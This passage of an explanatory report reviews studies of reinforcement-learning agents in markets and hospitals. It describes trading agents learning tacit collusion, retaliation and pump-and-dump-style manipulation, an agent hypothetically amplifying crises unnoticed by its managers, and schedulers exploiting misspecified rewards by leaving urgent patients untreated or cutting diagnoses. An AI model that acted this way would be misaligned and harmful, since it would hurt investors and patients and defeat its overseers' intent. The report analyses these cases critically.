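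With untrained agents, the price fell sharply and did not recover. With trained agents that had stopped learning, it returned to its earlier level. With agents that were still learning, it recovered only partly. During the sales, the market makers in this last group learned to expect lower prices when sell orders were using up the offers to buy, and to quote less generous prices. Yao and colleagues consider the partial recovery the most realistic result, because a large sale in a real market often leaves the price somewhat lower.

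A full recovery is better for an investor who needs to sell during the fall, especially as nothing had happened to the company in this simulation. The market with frozen agents, which had stopped learning, recovered well from the sales but was more prone to extreme jumps. Yao and colleagues measured this using kurtosis, which is high when rare, extreme jumps account for much of a price's movement. Over two-minute intervals, kurtosis was 54 with frozen agents, 3.8 with agents that continued to learn, and 2.4 for real shares.

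The market makers' reward explains much of the recovery. Half of it was based on trading profit and half on supplying a target share of the offers in the order book. They also had to place an offer to buy and an offer to sell at every step, so they could not leave the market, as many market makers did in May 2010. The other traders had targets for how often to buy and sell, which kept some buyers in the market. The experiment shows that learning agents can help a market to recover when they are rewarded for continuing to trade. It gives little indication of what market makers rewarded only for profit would do. The study is also small, with ten simulations.

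*Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025) describes a newer simulator for training agents, which combines real recorded orders, timed to the nanosecond, with simulated traders. An agent could train on the orders from a day when buyers disappeared, although the people who placed those orders cannot react to the agent.

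## Collusion and price manipulation that trading agents learn by themselves

The Q-learners that emptied a sound fund lost money by doing so. In other experiments, agents using the same learning rule have profited at other investors' expense, either by trading less than competitors normally would or by pushing a price away from its true value. Regulators have long pursued people for both practices, usually by looking for messages or a plan, but these agents send no messages and make no plan.

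### How collusion differs from manipulation and herding

Traders collude when they hold back from competing so that all of them earn more. People usually have to talk to arrange this. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) defines collusion by how traders behave, not by whether they communicate. The traders must earn more than they would in competition, and each must be able to make a quick gain at the others' expense by trading more aggressively. Programs can meet that definition without exchanging messages.

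Price manipulation means trading to move a price and profit from the movement. In a pump and dump, for example, a trader buys heavily, waits for others to follow the rising price, and then sells to them.

Herding, in which many traders respond the same way to the same signal, requires neither restraint nor a scheme. The twenty funds with a shared trigger price were herding, because each would have sold at 98 whatever the others did, and none gained from the others' sales. Giving the funds more varied software could reduce herding, but it might do little about collusion, because agents of quite different designs can each learn that restraint is profitable.

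### A simulated market with two informed traders

In the market that Dou and colleagues simulated, a new asset trades in every period. Its value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Two Q-learning agents know the value before they trade. Noise traders place random orders, and a large group of other investors ignores news about value, buying when the price is below 1 and selling when it is above. A market maker sees only the total of the agents' and noise traders' orders, and sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the risk of mispricing the asset.

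In the main version, each unit the agents buy raises the price by about 0.002. The table applies the paper's formulas to a period in which the asset is worth 2.

| How the agents trade | Units each buys | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| In competition | 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 |
| As a cartel | 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 |
| One breaks away from the cartel | 188 and 125 | 1.63 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

When the agents compete, each one's order is the best reply to the other's. If they form a cartel, they buy less, so the price stays further below the true value and each unit earns more. But either agent could then gain about 8 by buying more, while the other would lose about 16. Rational traders who met only once would therefore compete.

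Dou and colleagues scored the agents' profits on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel) and ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

### With little noise, aggressive trading brings punishment

When random orders had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the agents scored about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. Each agent's state included the previous period's price and value. With so little noise, a large move in the price towards the value meant someone had placed a large order.

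The agents learned to use this in stages. Early in training, when both traded at random, large orders earned the most, so both agents placed large orders as exploration faded. They were then competing, which lowered their estimates of what those orders would earn. Through occasional exploration, the agents found that small orders earned more after periods of only moderate price moves. Small orders also kept price moves moderate, which led back to the same state. After a big price move, the agents still estimated that a large order would earn the most.

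The result works like a threat, although neither agent models the other. Dou and colleagues checked this by forcing one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period. Its profit rose and the other's fell. In the next period both agents traded aggressively and earned less than usual, and a weaker reaction followed in the period after that. The researchers also disturbed the price with random orders from outside. Orders worth 0.25% of an agent's usual trade produced no reaction on average, while orders worth 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all produced roughly the same burst of aggressive trading, which is consistent with a threshold. When the researchers removed the previous price from the agents' state, the score fell to zero.

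### With much noise, a learning bias has a similar effect

With random orders a thousand times larger, the agents again earned more than competitors would, but for a different reason. A typical random order now moved the price by about 0.2. In the example above, a move of that size changes the profit on an order of 167 units by 33 and on one of 125 units by 25. An agent gains only about 7 by choosing 167 while the other buys 125, so these random changes in profit easily hide the gain.

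Bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck on what an agent learns. After an unlucky large loss on a big order, the agent avoids such orders, so its estimate of their value stays too low. This is known as the hot stove effect. After a lucky gain, the agent repeats the order, and the new results gradually correct its estimate. Noise affects the results of big orders more, so the agent is more likely to drop them. Both agents end up trading less aggressively, and each benefits from the other's restraint.

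The agents don't punish each other in this version. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more aggressively, it gained, the other lost, and both carried on as before in the next period. The discount factor, which is how much the agents value future rewards, also had little effect, whereas with little noise, a higher discount factor led to more collusion. Dou and colleagues call the version with punishment "artificial intelligence" and the version with the bias "artificial stupidity". They acknowledge that some economists would not count the second as collusion.

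The punishment pattern dominated when the standard deviation of random orders was below about 3, and the learning bias dominated above about 20. Profits were lower between these levels, where there was too much noise for an agent to detect a large order by its rival but not enough to stop agents from placing large orders.

The agents could choose only among 15 order sizes, from just below the cartel's order to just above the competitive one (about 121 to 171 units when the asset is worth 2). Two agents picking at random would already score about 0.68, so a score of 0.75 is weak evidence of collusion by itself. The main evidence for learned punishment is the reactions to the forced trades and the fall to zero without the previous price. With a lot of noise, some of the extra profit may come from agents that learned very little. But at the highest level of noise tested, each agent earned about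 54.5, or roughly 0.9 on the same scale, so the agents also seem to have a real bias towards small orders.

### What collusion costs other investors

Collusion makes prices less accurate. In the example, an asset worth 2 trades at 1.67 under competition and 1.50 under a cartel, so the pricing error grows by half. Dou and colleagues found that more collusion was associated with larger pricing errors, less informative prices and lower liquidity. They measured liquidity by how much of a random order the market maker had to absorb.

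Which traders lose money depends on the size of the noise traders' random orders. When these orders were small, the two agents earned about 54 each, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. When the orders were a thousand times larger, those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Most of this loss arises because the agents had information about the asset's value that the other traders lacked, not because they colluded. Two competing agents with the same information would have taken about 98 in total.

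The damage also shrank as more agents traded. When Dou and colleagues raised the number of agents from two to nine, prices became more accurate and the market became more liquid. With little noise, the score began to fall only from four agents onwards.

### Would the pattern survive in a real market?

The agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, with a session counted as settled once no strategy had changed for a million periods. If each period lasted one second, 20 million periods would take nearly three and a half years of New York trading hours, and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. Real periods would last longer than a second, because a period ends only when the asset's value becomes known. For an option that expires daily, 20 million periods would take about 80,000 years.

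The simulation kept conditions constant for longer than any real market does. Values and random orders came from the same distributions throughout, and the same agents traded from start to finish. In real markets, traders change their programs and new firms enter.

Dou and colleagues answer that firms train such agents in simulators before using them, because learning in a live market is too slow and expensive. A full experiment of 1,000 sessions took at most six hours on their computers. Simulators solve the problem of time, but the agents in these experiments learned against each other from the start. If two firms trained their agents separately, the agents might end up with different thresholds, and each could treat the other's ordinary trades as aggression. The learning bias would transfer more easily, since an agent can learn to trade timidly in its own firm's simulator without any particular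 partner.

A rival can also break collusion that comes from this bias more easily than collusion that depends on retaliation. A firm whose agent had learned the true payoffs would trade harder and keep the extra profit, because timid agents do not retaliate. Its competitors would then have a reason to fix their own software. Where agents do retaliate, a newcomer that trades hard gains only briefly, but its orders keep triggering aggressive trading by the others, so the market may still become competitive. Dou and colleagues did not test this, because they fixed the number of agents in every run.

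Goldstein's argument for trusting simulated markets supports the claim that Q-learners can learn to collude. How often they would do so is much less certain, because of the length of the training and the fixed set of traders.

### Agents that plan ahead

The basic Q-learner reacts to past results. In a follow-up paper, *Financial market fragility in the era of AI planning* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji used agents with added structure that helps them anticipate what will happen next. They also added momentum traders, who follow price trends, to the market. Goldstein describes the experiment in his account of both papers.

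When the asset's true value rose, the planning agents bought together and drove the price above the new value. They then reduced their holdings as the price fell back to that value, profiting from both the rise and the fall at the momentum traders' expense. The planning agents did not communicate. Neither basic Q-learners nor competing traders behaved this way. According to Goldstein, the mechanism resembles the punishment pattern but requires more, because the agents have to follow a whole path of prices, not just maintain a level of restraint.

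Suppose the value of a share rises from 100 to 104. The agents buy at an average of 103, followers push the price to 110, and the agents sell at an average of 107. The agents make 4 a share, and the followers are left with shares worth 104. In this invented example, the profit depends on the price overshooting the share's value.

Manipulation is more relevant to crashes than collusion is. Colluding agents trade too little, so the price moves too little, and they contribute to a crash only indirectly, by making the market less liquid. Planning agents manipulate the price by pushing it too high and then helping to bring it back down. A flash crash is the reverse, a sharp fall followed by a recovery. Followers add to both the rise and the fall. Goldstein links collusion to worse liquidity and less informative prices, and manipulation to volatility and fragility.

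The overshoot in Goldstein's example differs from a flash crash because it begins with a real change in value. His account gives no figures for the size of the overshoot or the amount of training, so its severity is hard to judge. The scheme also depends on other investors following the price movement. If enough of them bet against the overshoot, as the RL agent trained on bubbles did in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the planning agents would have nobody to sell to at a high price.

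### Can an agent find manipulation with little data?

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (July 2026), Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo asked whether a single agent could learn to manipulate a price from a realistic amount of experience. The opportunity for manipulation came from the way trades moved the price, and the study used no followers.

In their market, an order of v units permanently shifts the price by an amount proportional to v to the power 0.1, so a large order has barely more lasting effect than a small one. Twenty purchases of one unit each push the price up about 15 times as far as a single sale of twenty units pushes it down. A trader can therefore raise the price by buying in small steps, then sell everything at once. This strategy is limited because each order also gets a worse price in proportion to its size, which makes a big final sale expensive.

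The agent used deep reinforcement learning and had 21 trading steps per episode. It started and ended each episode with no shares, so that it could not profit just from owning something that rose. Its state contained only its holdings, the time and the price. Tsaknaki and colleagues trained the agent for 500 episodes and then tested it 1,000 times. They compared it with a conventional method that already had the right equations but had to estimate their parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, and with a strategy computed from the true parameters. The table gives average profits in ten-thousandths of a unit of money.

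| Volatility | RL agent | Equations fitted to 500 orders | Equations fitted to 5,000 orders | True parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |

At the two lower volatilities, the RL agent made a small but statistically significant profit. The conventional method lost heavily with the same amount of data because errors in its estimates led it to trade the wrong amounts. With ten times as much data, the conventional method beat the agent, but only at the lowest volatility.

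Five hundred episodes is far fewer than the millions of periods in the collusion experiments, so slow learning is not a general defence against manipulation. But the agent had less to discover than the paper's title suggests. It mainly had to learn how much to trade, because its reward credited it for buying at every step and the simulation forced it to sell whatever it held at the end. When the researchers reversed the sign in the reward, the agent sold first instead.

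Only the highest volatility that Tsaknaki and colleagues tested came from a real share, Microsoft in April 2018. At that level, neither the agent's profit nor that of the strategy with the true parameters could be distinguished from zero in 1,000 tests. Volatility makes a small average gain harder to detect but doesn't remove it, so a firm that made many thousands of such round trips might still profit, though it would have to accept large swings along the way. The assumed power of 0.1 also makes manipulation easier than a power closer to 1 would.

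Some earlier evidence supports the version with followers. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Takanobu Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm, a method that develops better strategies from random variations, discovered a pump and dump in a market with trend-following traders.

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (October 2026), Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues trained three types of RL agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. "Rational" agents were penalised for volatility and frequent trading, "herd-followers" got a bonus for following recent price trends, and "manipulators" got a bonus for trading a lot. Herd-followers had hours with losses above 2% most often, but these episodes were short. Manipulators had the fewest episodes, but theirs lasted the longest.

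These results are weak evidence about manipulation. The agents traded on recorded prices that they could not move, and each trained alone, so none could manipulate anything. The losses were those of the agents' own strategies, not the market's. Each setting had only one training run. For two of the three coins, one version of the rational agent stopped trading altogether. Aldridge and colleagues present the work as a pilot and conclude that regulators should target particular behaviour rather than volatility itself.

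### Could an agent learn to profit from a crisis?

In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) imagined two trading agents built on neural networks. One, Val, estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the price differs from that estimate. The other, Flo, predicts what other traders will do. A sudden rush of selling hurts Val, whose model assumes that prices return to their true value. Flo can profit by selling before other traders do.

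Hall then argues that if Flo earns most when markets are unstable, maximising profit gives it an incentive to make instability more likely or more severe. It might learn to amplify any outside shock. This habit would have no visible effect on normal days, so its managers could watch it for months without seeing a warning sign.

Hall offers this as a thought experiment about possible future agents, and says he had not seen it in the market at the time. Later experiments support parts of it. Planning agents profited from exaggerating a price movement, and an RL agent learned to trade on its own effect on the price. Neither experiment involved a market already in crisis. An agent would also have to encounter many shocks to learn to exploit them, and shocks are rare in real markets. A firm could train its agent on thousands of simulated crises instead, but it would then have a chance to notice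 what the agent did in them.

An agent can lose money by amplifying a shock. If it sells into a panic, it has to buy back before the price recovers to make a profit, and in May 2010 the E-mini recovered within minutes. If other agents learn to buy near the bottom, deepening the fall becomes less profitable.

Officials have become more vocal about these risks without claiming that they have materialised. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, according to Jakubowski's summary, Hall warned of collusion and amplified volatility as well as the threat to liquidity. The same month, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on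 AI risks to financial system* also reports that 87% of the people the Fed had surveyed named AI as a salient risk, and lists their concerns as cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a slowdown in AI earnings. Neither Hall nor Barr appears to have put a probability on learned collusion or manipulation.

### Intent, communication and the law

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main law against cartels, applies to financial markets alongside securities law. Dou and colleagues explain that enforcement focuses on explicit communication or evidence of shared intent. Goldstein says this is because people find it very hard to sustain collusion without talking, so if investigators find no communication, there was probably no collusion.

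That inference fails for the simulated agents. They interacted only through trades, and their designers told them only to make money. An investigator who examined one agent's table would find higher values for small orders after moderate price moves, but no evidence of an agreement. Manipulation raises a similar difficulty. Emails or testimony may reveal that a person bought in order to sell to followers, but a planning agent has only estimates of what each action will earn. Goldstein concludes that regulators may have to change their approach, and he sees a stronger reason to do so with manipulation than with collusion because manipulation can threaten the market's stability.

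Judging by results alone would also cause problems. An informed trader acting alone has good reason to trade less aggressively, since a large order reveals what the trader knows, and from outside this can look the same as collusion. The learning bias is harder still to regulate, because a rule against its effects would penalise firms whose agents trade too cautiously. There is no obvious technical fix either. Regulators might limit what agents can remember, since removing the previous price from the agents' state ended the punishment pattern, but Dou and colleagues warn that such limits could make the learning bias worse.

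Hall argues for keeping the existing rules because British regulators already hold trading managers to standards of conduct, and managers must ensure that their algorithms comply. If a manager uses a complex agent where a simpler one would have done, and the added complexity causes harm, Hall considers the manager responsible. On this view, nobody has to show that a neural network intended anything. He also suggests training agents on the regulatory rule book and checking that they have learned to comply rather than just to avoid getting caught.

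This works best when a manager knew, or should have known, what the agent would do. A firm whose own tests showed its agent inflating prices could hardly claim ignorance after deploying it. This approach works less well for collusion between firms, where each manager's agent may have behaved well when tested alone.

Investigators might not need to establish intent for some kinds of manipulation. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained began and ended with no shares, and in their market any expected profit came entirely from its own effect on the price. A market maker may also end the day with few shares, but it profits from the spread. With detailed records like those from May 2010, an investigator could try to estimate whether a series of trades would have made money if they had not moved the price. The estimate would be uncertain in a volatile market, for the same reason that the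 agent's profit was hard to detect there.

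## How a learning scheduler allots hospital time, and who can lose

A hospital scheduler decides which patients wait for limited rooms and staff. Its choices depend largely on how its designers represented the hospital's work as states, actions and a reward.

### A points system for operations

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Operating Rooms Scheduling under Uncertainty* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses RL to schedule six simulated operating rooms through a ten-hour day of 100 six-minute slots. Each day begins with 55 planned operations. About eight urgent patients arrive at random times, and on roughly two days in five an event such as a traffic accident brings in five emergency patients at once. The expected work is 13% more than the rooms can handle in regular hours, so some patients must wait for another day or staff must stay late.

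The state includes the time, the queue for each of eight types of operation, and what each room is doing. When a room is free, the action is to start the next patient from one of the queues or to leave the room idle. The rooms share one policy and choose in turn, so two of them never take the same patient. The reward for the day is

R = Σ (u − c × w²) − 0.005 × overtime

The sum Σ runs over the patients who had surgery that day. Each adds u points, depending on the type of operation. The wait w is measured in slots, from the planned time for planned patients and from arrival for everyone else. The weight c is 0.002 for planned patients, 0.004 for urgent ones and 0.005 for emergencies. Because the wait is squared, the second hour of a delay adds three times as much penalty as the first. Overtime is the total number of slots worked after closing across the six rooms.

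The table shows what these weights imply. In the last column, the penalty for waiting has used up all the points for the operation.

| Operation | Average length | Points | Points per hour of surgery | Wait after which treating the patient lowers the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 24 minutes | 8 | 20 | 4.5 hours (urgent) |
| Moderate | 54 minutes | 12 | 13 | 5.5 hours (urgent) |
| Long | 2.4 hours | 30 | 12.5 | 8.7 hours (urgent) |
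| Complex | 3.5 hours | 50 | 14 | 10 hours (emergency) |

The score includes only patients who get surgery, so leaving a patient untreated does not lower it. Treating an urgent patient who needs a minor operation and has waited five hours would change the score by 8 − 0.004 × 50² = −2 points, so the agent scores higher by leaving that patient untreated. The agent must also take each queue in order, so one such patient can hold up others who need the same type of operation.

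Overtime is almost free. An hour of it costs 0.05 points, so a single minor operation pays for 160 hours.

### What the agent learned

The agent trained on 16,000 simulated days, which took about two hours on an Apple M2 chip. Liu and colleagues examined its schedules and found that it grouped short, similar operations one after another in the same room, which saves time on cleaning and changing instruments. It put long operations early in the day and short ones late, spread the long ones across the rooms, and moved urgent patients ahead of planned ones. When there wasn't enough time, it postponed planned operations worth fewer points. The agent learned these rules without anyone writing them, and they are mostly sensible. But grouping similar operations can let a patient go ahead of somebody who has waited longer.

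The researchers compared the learned policy with six fixed rules on 500 further days. The table gives daily averages for the learned policy and three of the rules.

| Policy | Reward | Planned operations done (of 55) | Urgent or emergency patients untreated | Overtime, all rooms | Reward on emergency days | Untreated on emergency days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 772.6 | 45.1 | 0.41 | 4.6 hours | 814.3 | 1.02 |
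| Planned patients first, longest operations first | 758.6 | 54.5 | 4.07 | 7.7 hours | 837.8 | 7.51 |
| Urgent patients first, longest operations first | 738.2 | 38.5 | 0.22 | 4.0 hours | 781.1 | 0.59 |
| Follow the day's plan, fitting in urgent patients at once if possible | 669.3 | 37.1 | 0.15 | 3.2 hours | 776.9 | 0.43 |

Liu and colleagues say the learned policy outperformed all six rules across seven measures. It had the best average when they rescaled the measures and weighted them equally. But it ranked first on only one measure, the reward it was trained on, where it beat the best rule by less than 2%.

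On emergency days, the rule that put planned patients first earned the highest reward. It left 7.5 of about 13 urgent and emergency patients untreated on such a day. It also led to 13 hours of overtime, which lowered the reward by less than 0.7 points. A real hospital would presumably call in a night team, but most people would consider a reward that ranks this policy first misspecified. The learned policy scored lower but served urgent and emergency patients much better, so an agent that earned more of this reward might have served them worse.

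The rule that followed the day's plan left the fewest urgent patients untreated, but it led to eight fewer planned operations a day than the learned policy. The learned policy led to about 30 more planned operations for each additional urgent patient it left untreated. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what was wrong with the patients, and the points used to compare the policies depend on weights that somebody chose. Liu and colleagues recommend that hospitals set those weights together with the people affected and the finance department.

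The researchers did not measure fairness, but they warn that a policy which optimises overtime may move burdens from some staff to others, and they suggest soft caps on long shifts. For patients, they suggest minimum service levels or extra weight for groups that would otherwise lose out, such as those waiting for particular surgical specialties.

### Heart scans and emergency beds

Sun, Tierney and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab*, simulated a heart ultrasound laboratory at a Stanford children's hospital. The laboratory, which also scans fetuses, has seven rooms, six sonographers to do the scans and 38 booked patients a day. Every minute, the agent chooses how many patients to call from each of six groups, which are defined by whether the scan is fetal and whether the patient arrived early, on time or late.

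The reward consists only of penalties. Each minute, the agent loses 4 points for every on-time patient who is waiting, 2 for every late patient, and none for early patients until their appointment is near. It loses another 10 for each on-time or late patient if a suitable room and sonographer are free. Sun and colleagues made that penalty large because, early in training, an agent had left rooms empty while patients waited. Unlike in the operating rooms, the agent keeps losing points while a patient goes untreated.

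Over 365 simulated days, the learned policy kept patients waiting about as long as the best simple rule, which takes on-time patients first, then late ones, then early ones. The two policies made identical choices on more than 80% of the days. Where they differed, the agent tended not to call early arrivals, even at 8 a.m., when calling them would have delayed hardly anyone, and it held back late patients during the midday rush. The agent was worse than the rule at finishing on time. The data cover one week and 184 patients, and all the results come from a single training run, so another run could turn out better or worse.

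Cheng, Argon and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions*, studied boarding, in which patients whom doctors have decided to admit wait in the emergency department for a ward bed. Hospitals usually request the bed only after that decision. The researchers' deep Q-learning agent instead decides every hour how many beds to request in advance, given the patients in the department and the beds already on order. Its cost for the hour is

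a² + b × (patients boarding) + e × (prepared beds standing empty)

where a is the number of beds requested and managers choose b and e. The square discourages sudden large requests, since asking for four beds at once costs 16 and asking for one an hour costs 4 in total.

In a simulation based on a large emergency department in North Carolina, patients boarded for an average of 248 minutes under current practice. The RL agent and two other methods cut this to between 77 and 179 minutes, depending on the weights. Prepared beds stood empty for an average of about an hour and a half when boarding was cut to 77 minutes, and about a minute when it was cut to 179. The formula penalizes empty beds but doesn't account for the planned patients who might otherwise have been in them.

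Cheng and colleagues adapted a simple formula from the problem of how many newspapers a seller should stock, and it generally gave the best balance between boarding and empty beds. The RL agent's advantage was steadier requests. So in two of these three studies a simple rule roughly matched or beat the learned policy, and in the third the best rule came within 2% of the learned policy's reward. A hospital that can get most of the benefit from a rule its managers can read has a fairly weak reason to accept a neural network.

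### A clinic rewarded for patients seen

None of these rewards depends on whether anyone finds a disease. An invented clinic, based on the same idea as Faculty's hospital thought experiment, shows how much that can matter. It has 100 slots a week. New patients take two slots each, and 5% of them have a serious undetected disease. Follow-up patients take one slot each, and 0.5% of them have such a disease.

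| Bookings in a week | Patients seen | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| 40 new patients and 20 follow-ups | 60 | 2.1 |
| 20 new patients and 60 follow-ups | 80 | 1.3 |
| 100 follow-ups | 100 | 0.5 |

The clinic starts with the first schedule. An agent rewarded with one point per patient ends up choosing the third, because follow-ups earn one point per slot and new patients earn half a point per slot. The reward rises by two thirds, and detection falls by three quarters. If 200 clinics used the agent, they would miss 320 cases a week that they would have found under the first schedule.

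That figure is probably an upper limit for such clinics. Real clinics don't have endless follow-ups to book, and some of the missed patients would get a diagnosis elsewhere or later. A fall this large would be easy to notice if anyone counted diagnoses, since the clinic would diagnose about 4 cases in eight weeks instead of 17. A scheduler that dropped only a few new patients a week could go unnoticed for much longer.

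Suppose the clinic adds v points for every case found. A slot is then worth (1 + 0.05v)/2 points if it goes to a new patient and 1 + 0.005v points if it goes to a follow-up. These are equal when v is 25. The agent still books only follow-ups when v is below 25, and when v is above 25 it books 50 new patients and the clinic finds 2.5 cases, but nobody with a known illness gets a check-up. No value of v makes the original mix the best choice, because the value of a slot does not depend on how many patients of the same kind the clinic has already booked.

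Requiring at least 40 new patients a week restores the original schedule, but that schedule has 40 fewer visits than the one the agent would otherwise choose. If only 30 new patients turn up one week, a rigid minimum also leaves 20 slots empty.

### What full use does to waiting

A reward for patients seen, or for keeping rooms busy, also encourages the scheduler to fill every slot. The standard model of a simple queue shows how this affects patients. People arrive at random, one doctor treats them in order, and appointments vary randomly in length. Let ρ be the share of time the doctor is busy, and W the average wait, measured in average appointment lengths.

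Each patient spends W + 1 appointment lengths in the clinic, counting their own appointment. On average ρ patients arrive per appointment length, so at any moment there are ρ(W + 1) patients in the clinic. A new arrival has to wait for all of them, at an average of one appointment length each. So W = ρ(W + 1), which gives

W = ρ / (1 − ρ)

When a doctor is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 4 appointment lengths, and at 95% it is 19. If appointments average 20 minutes, those waits are 80 minutes and over six hours. Going from 80% to 95% lets the doctor see 19% more patients but makes the average wait nearly five times as long.

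Waits in a booked clinic would be shorter than this, because appointments spread out the arrivals and the queue clears when the clinic closes each night. The formula is a better guide to hospital beds and urgent services that run around the clock. But waits rise steeply near full capacity in almost any system where arrivals or treatment times are unpredictable.

Spare time can therefore be worth keeping in the schedule. Dolatkhah, Hashemi Doulabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement-learning-based Column Generation Algorithm for Integrated Operating Room Planning and Scheduling*, used RL to help a conventional optimiser plan surgery. When they let the length of operations vary by up to 20% either way, a 120-minute buffer gave the lowest total cost. On days when everything runs to plan, the buffer leaves time unused that someone on the waiting list could have had, so an agent rewarded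 for full use would learn to remove it.

The heart-scan laboratory's penalty for idle rooms avoids part of this problem because it applies only while a suitable patient is waiting. But it discourages the agent from keeping a room free for a more urgent patient who may arrive in ten minutes.

### Long operations that keep moving to another day

The operating-room reward gives moderate and long operations the fewest points per hour, so an agent short of time gains least from doing them. The simulation also resets each test day to the same number of planned operations, so a patient whom the agent puts off does not return the next morning with a longer wait. The agent therefore has no incentive to avoid putting off the same patient repeatedly.

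Designers could carry each patient's wait over from day to day and penalize the scheduler for it whether or not the patient gets surgery. They could also set a maximum wait. In *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization*, Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026) give each department's agent a warning when patients have waited longer than the standard allows. But with a limit, a patient who is about to reach it may go ahead of a sicker one who arrived yesterday. If there is 13% more work than the rooms can handle, no limit can be met for every patient without overtime.

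Another fix guarantees each specialty some operating time. Báez, Hoyos and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage Operating Room Allocation Framework for Reducing Surgical Waiting Lists*, describe a public children's hospital in Chile where specialties tended to get fixed shares of the week, whatever the demand. Some built up long waiting lists while others had more time than they needed, which is the usual cost of a guarantee that nobody updates. The researchers' optimiser, which does not use RL, aims to give each specialty

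its share of time = total time × (hours of surgery on its list ÷ hours on all lists)

The method counts hours rather than patients, so a specialty gets as much time for ten four-hour operations as for forty one-hour operations. In a 20-week simulation, the hospital operated on more patients, with shorter waits, than it did with a more complex optimiser. However, a specialty cannot use extra rooms without extra surgeons, and a department could gain time by adding doubtful cases to its list.

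### Double-booking the patients most likely to stay away

A scheduling agent that is rewarded for seeing patients and penalized for making them wait has a reason to double-book people who often miss appointments. Suppose 40% of a clinic's patients miss 30% of their appointments, the rest miss 5%, and the clinic double-books ten slots. If the agent pairs only patients from the first group, both will turn up 49% of the time, so about five people will have to wait or accept a rushed visit. All of them will come from the group that already gets the least care.

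If the clinic picks the pairs at random, both patients turn up 72% of the time and about seven people lose out, only two or three of whom had been likely to miss their appointments. Random pairing shares the burden more fairly but increases it by nearly half. The heart-scan study is no help in weighing this trade-off, because its simulated patients all have the same 10% chance of not coming.

A hospital could instead let the agent double-book freely, as long as the two groups' waits stay close. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) simulates an emergency department with such limits, one on the gap between two groups' average waits and another on the gap between their 90th percentiles, the waits that one patient in ten exceeds. The second limit matters because two groups can have the same average wait even if a few people in one of them wait all day.

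A fairness weight in the reward is more flexible than a limit, but it is harder to predict how much benefit will be lost. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026), which uses doctors' appointments as an example, proposes two fairness rules for which the "price of fairness", the benefit lost by following the rule, is bounded. It also warns that a shortage of information about one population can lead to a very unbalanced allocation. People who seldom see a doctor have little in their medical records, so a scheduler that predicts need from those records may rank them too low even before it considers whether they will turn up.

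### Tired staff

Staff can lose even when the reward accounts for them. In the operating rooms, the agent's penalty for overtime is almost zero. A much larger penalty would send staff home earlier, but the agent would then presumably postpone more patients' operations. Sun and colleagues left sonographers' 30-minute lunch breaks out of their simulation because the timing is flexible and hard to model. An agent trained in that simulation would have no experience of scheduling around those breaks.

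Sharing work more evenly can disrupt patients' schedules less than reducing it. In *A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling*, Ambrosi, Bortolotto and colleagues (2026) used an optimiser to plan follow-up scans, with data from an Italian emergency radiology department. Moving patients by only one or two days from the date their doctors preferred substantially evened out the radiologists' workload. A change that small matters little for a routine check, but it could matter more for a patient whose scan is meant to show whether a bleed has stopped.

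### Harm that appears after the reward period

The heart-scan agent had a penalty for running late, but the discount factor made it count for little earlier in the day, when it mattered. The agent lost 50 points a minute for each patient still in the laboratory after 7 p.m. With γ at 0.99 per minute, a 50-point penalty at 7 p.m. is worth about 0.7 points at noon, less than the 4 points lost for keeping one on-time patient waiting for a minute. Sun and colleagues suggest adding earlier penalties, such as one for a growing backlog. These would give the agent useful feedback sooner, but a backlog at noon is sometimes harmless, and the agent might then rush to clear it, to the detriment of patients who need longer scans.

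Early discharge is more serious, since a patient who goes home too soon may become ill days after the agent has received its reward. The agents that Zhang and colleagues designed can speed up treatment and discharge in their departments by as much as 15%, so the reward includes a penalty for premature discharge. The agents also block transfers that appear unsafe based on records of past clinical decisions. If the penalty is too low, patients leave before they are ready, but if it is too high, people who are well enough to go home occupy beds that emergency department patients are waiting for. A hospital could set the penalty by counting how many patients return within a month, but it would have to wait for those results and allow for patients who go to a different hospital.

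Correcting the reward may not be enough. In the student project *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Site-of-Care Triage in a Sepsis Simulator*, Ozoemelam, Lau and Dong trained agents to decide where to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with options ranging from remote monitoring to intensive care. They tried nine learning algorithms with five versions of the reward. The changes altered what the agents did, but no version led to sensible triage, and even the best policy often kept patients with normal vital signs in intensive care. They suspect the problem lies in the simulator, which relied on intensive-care records and some hand-written assumptions to represent patients in every other setting. If simulated patients do better in intensive care than real ones would, an agent with a good reward can still learn to put patients there who don't need it.

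## Harm already done by targets and algorithms in health administration

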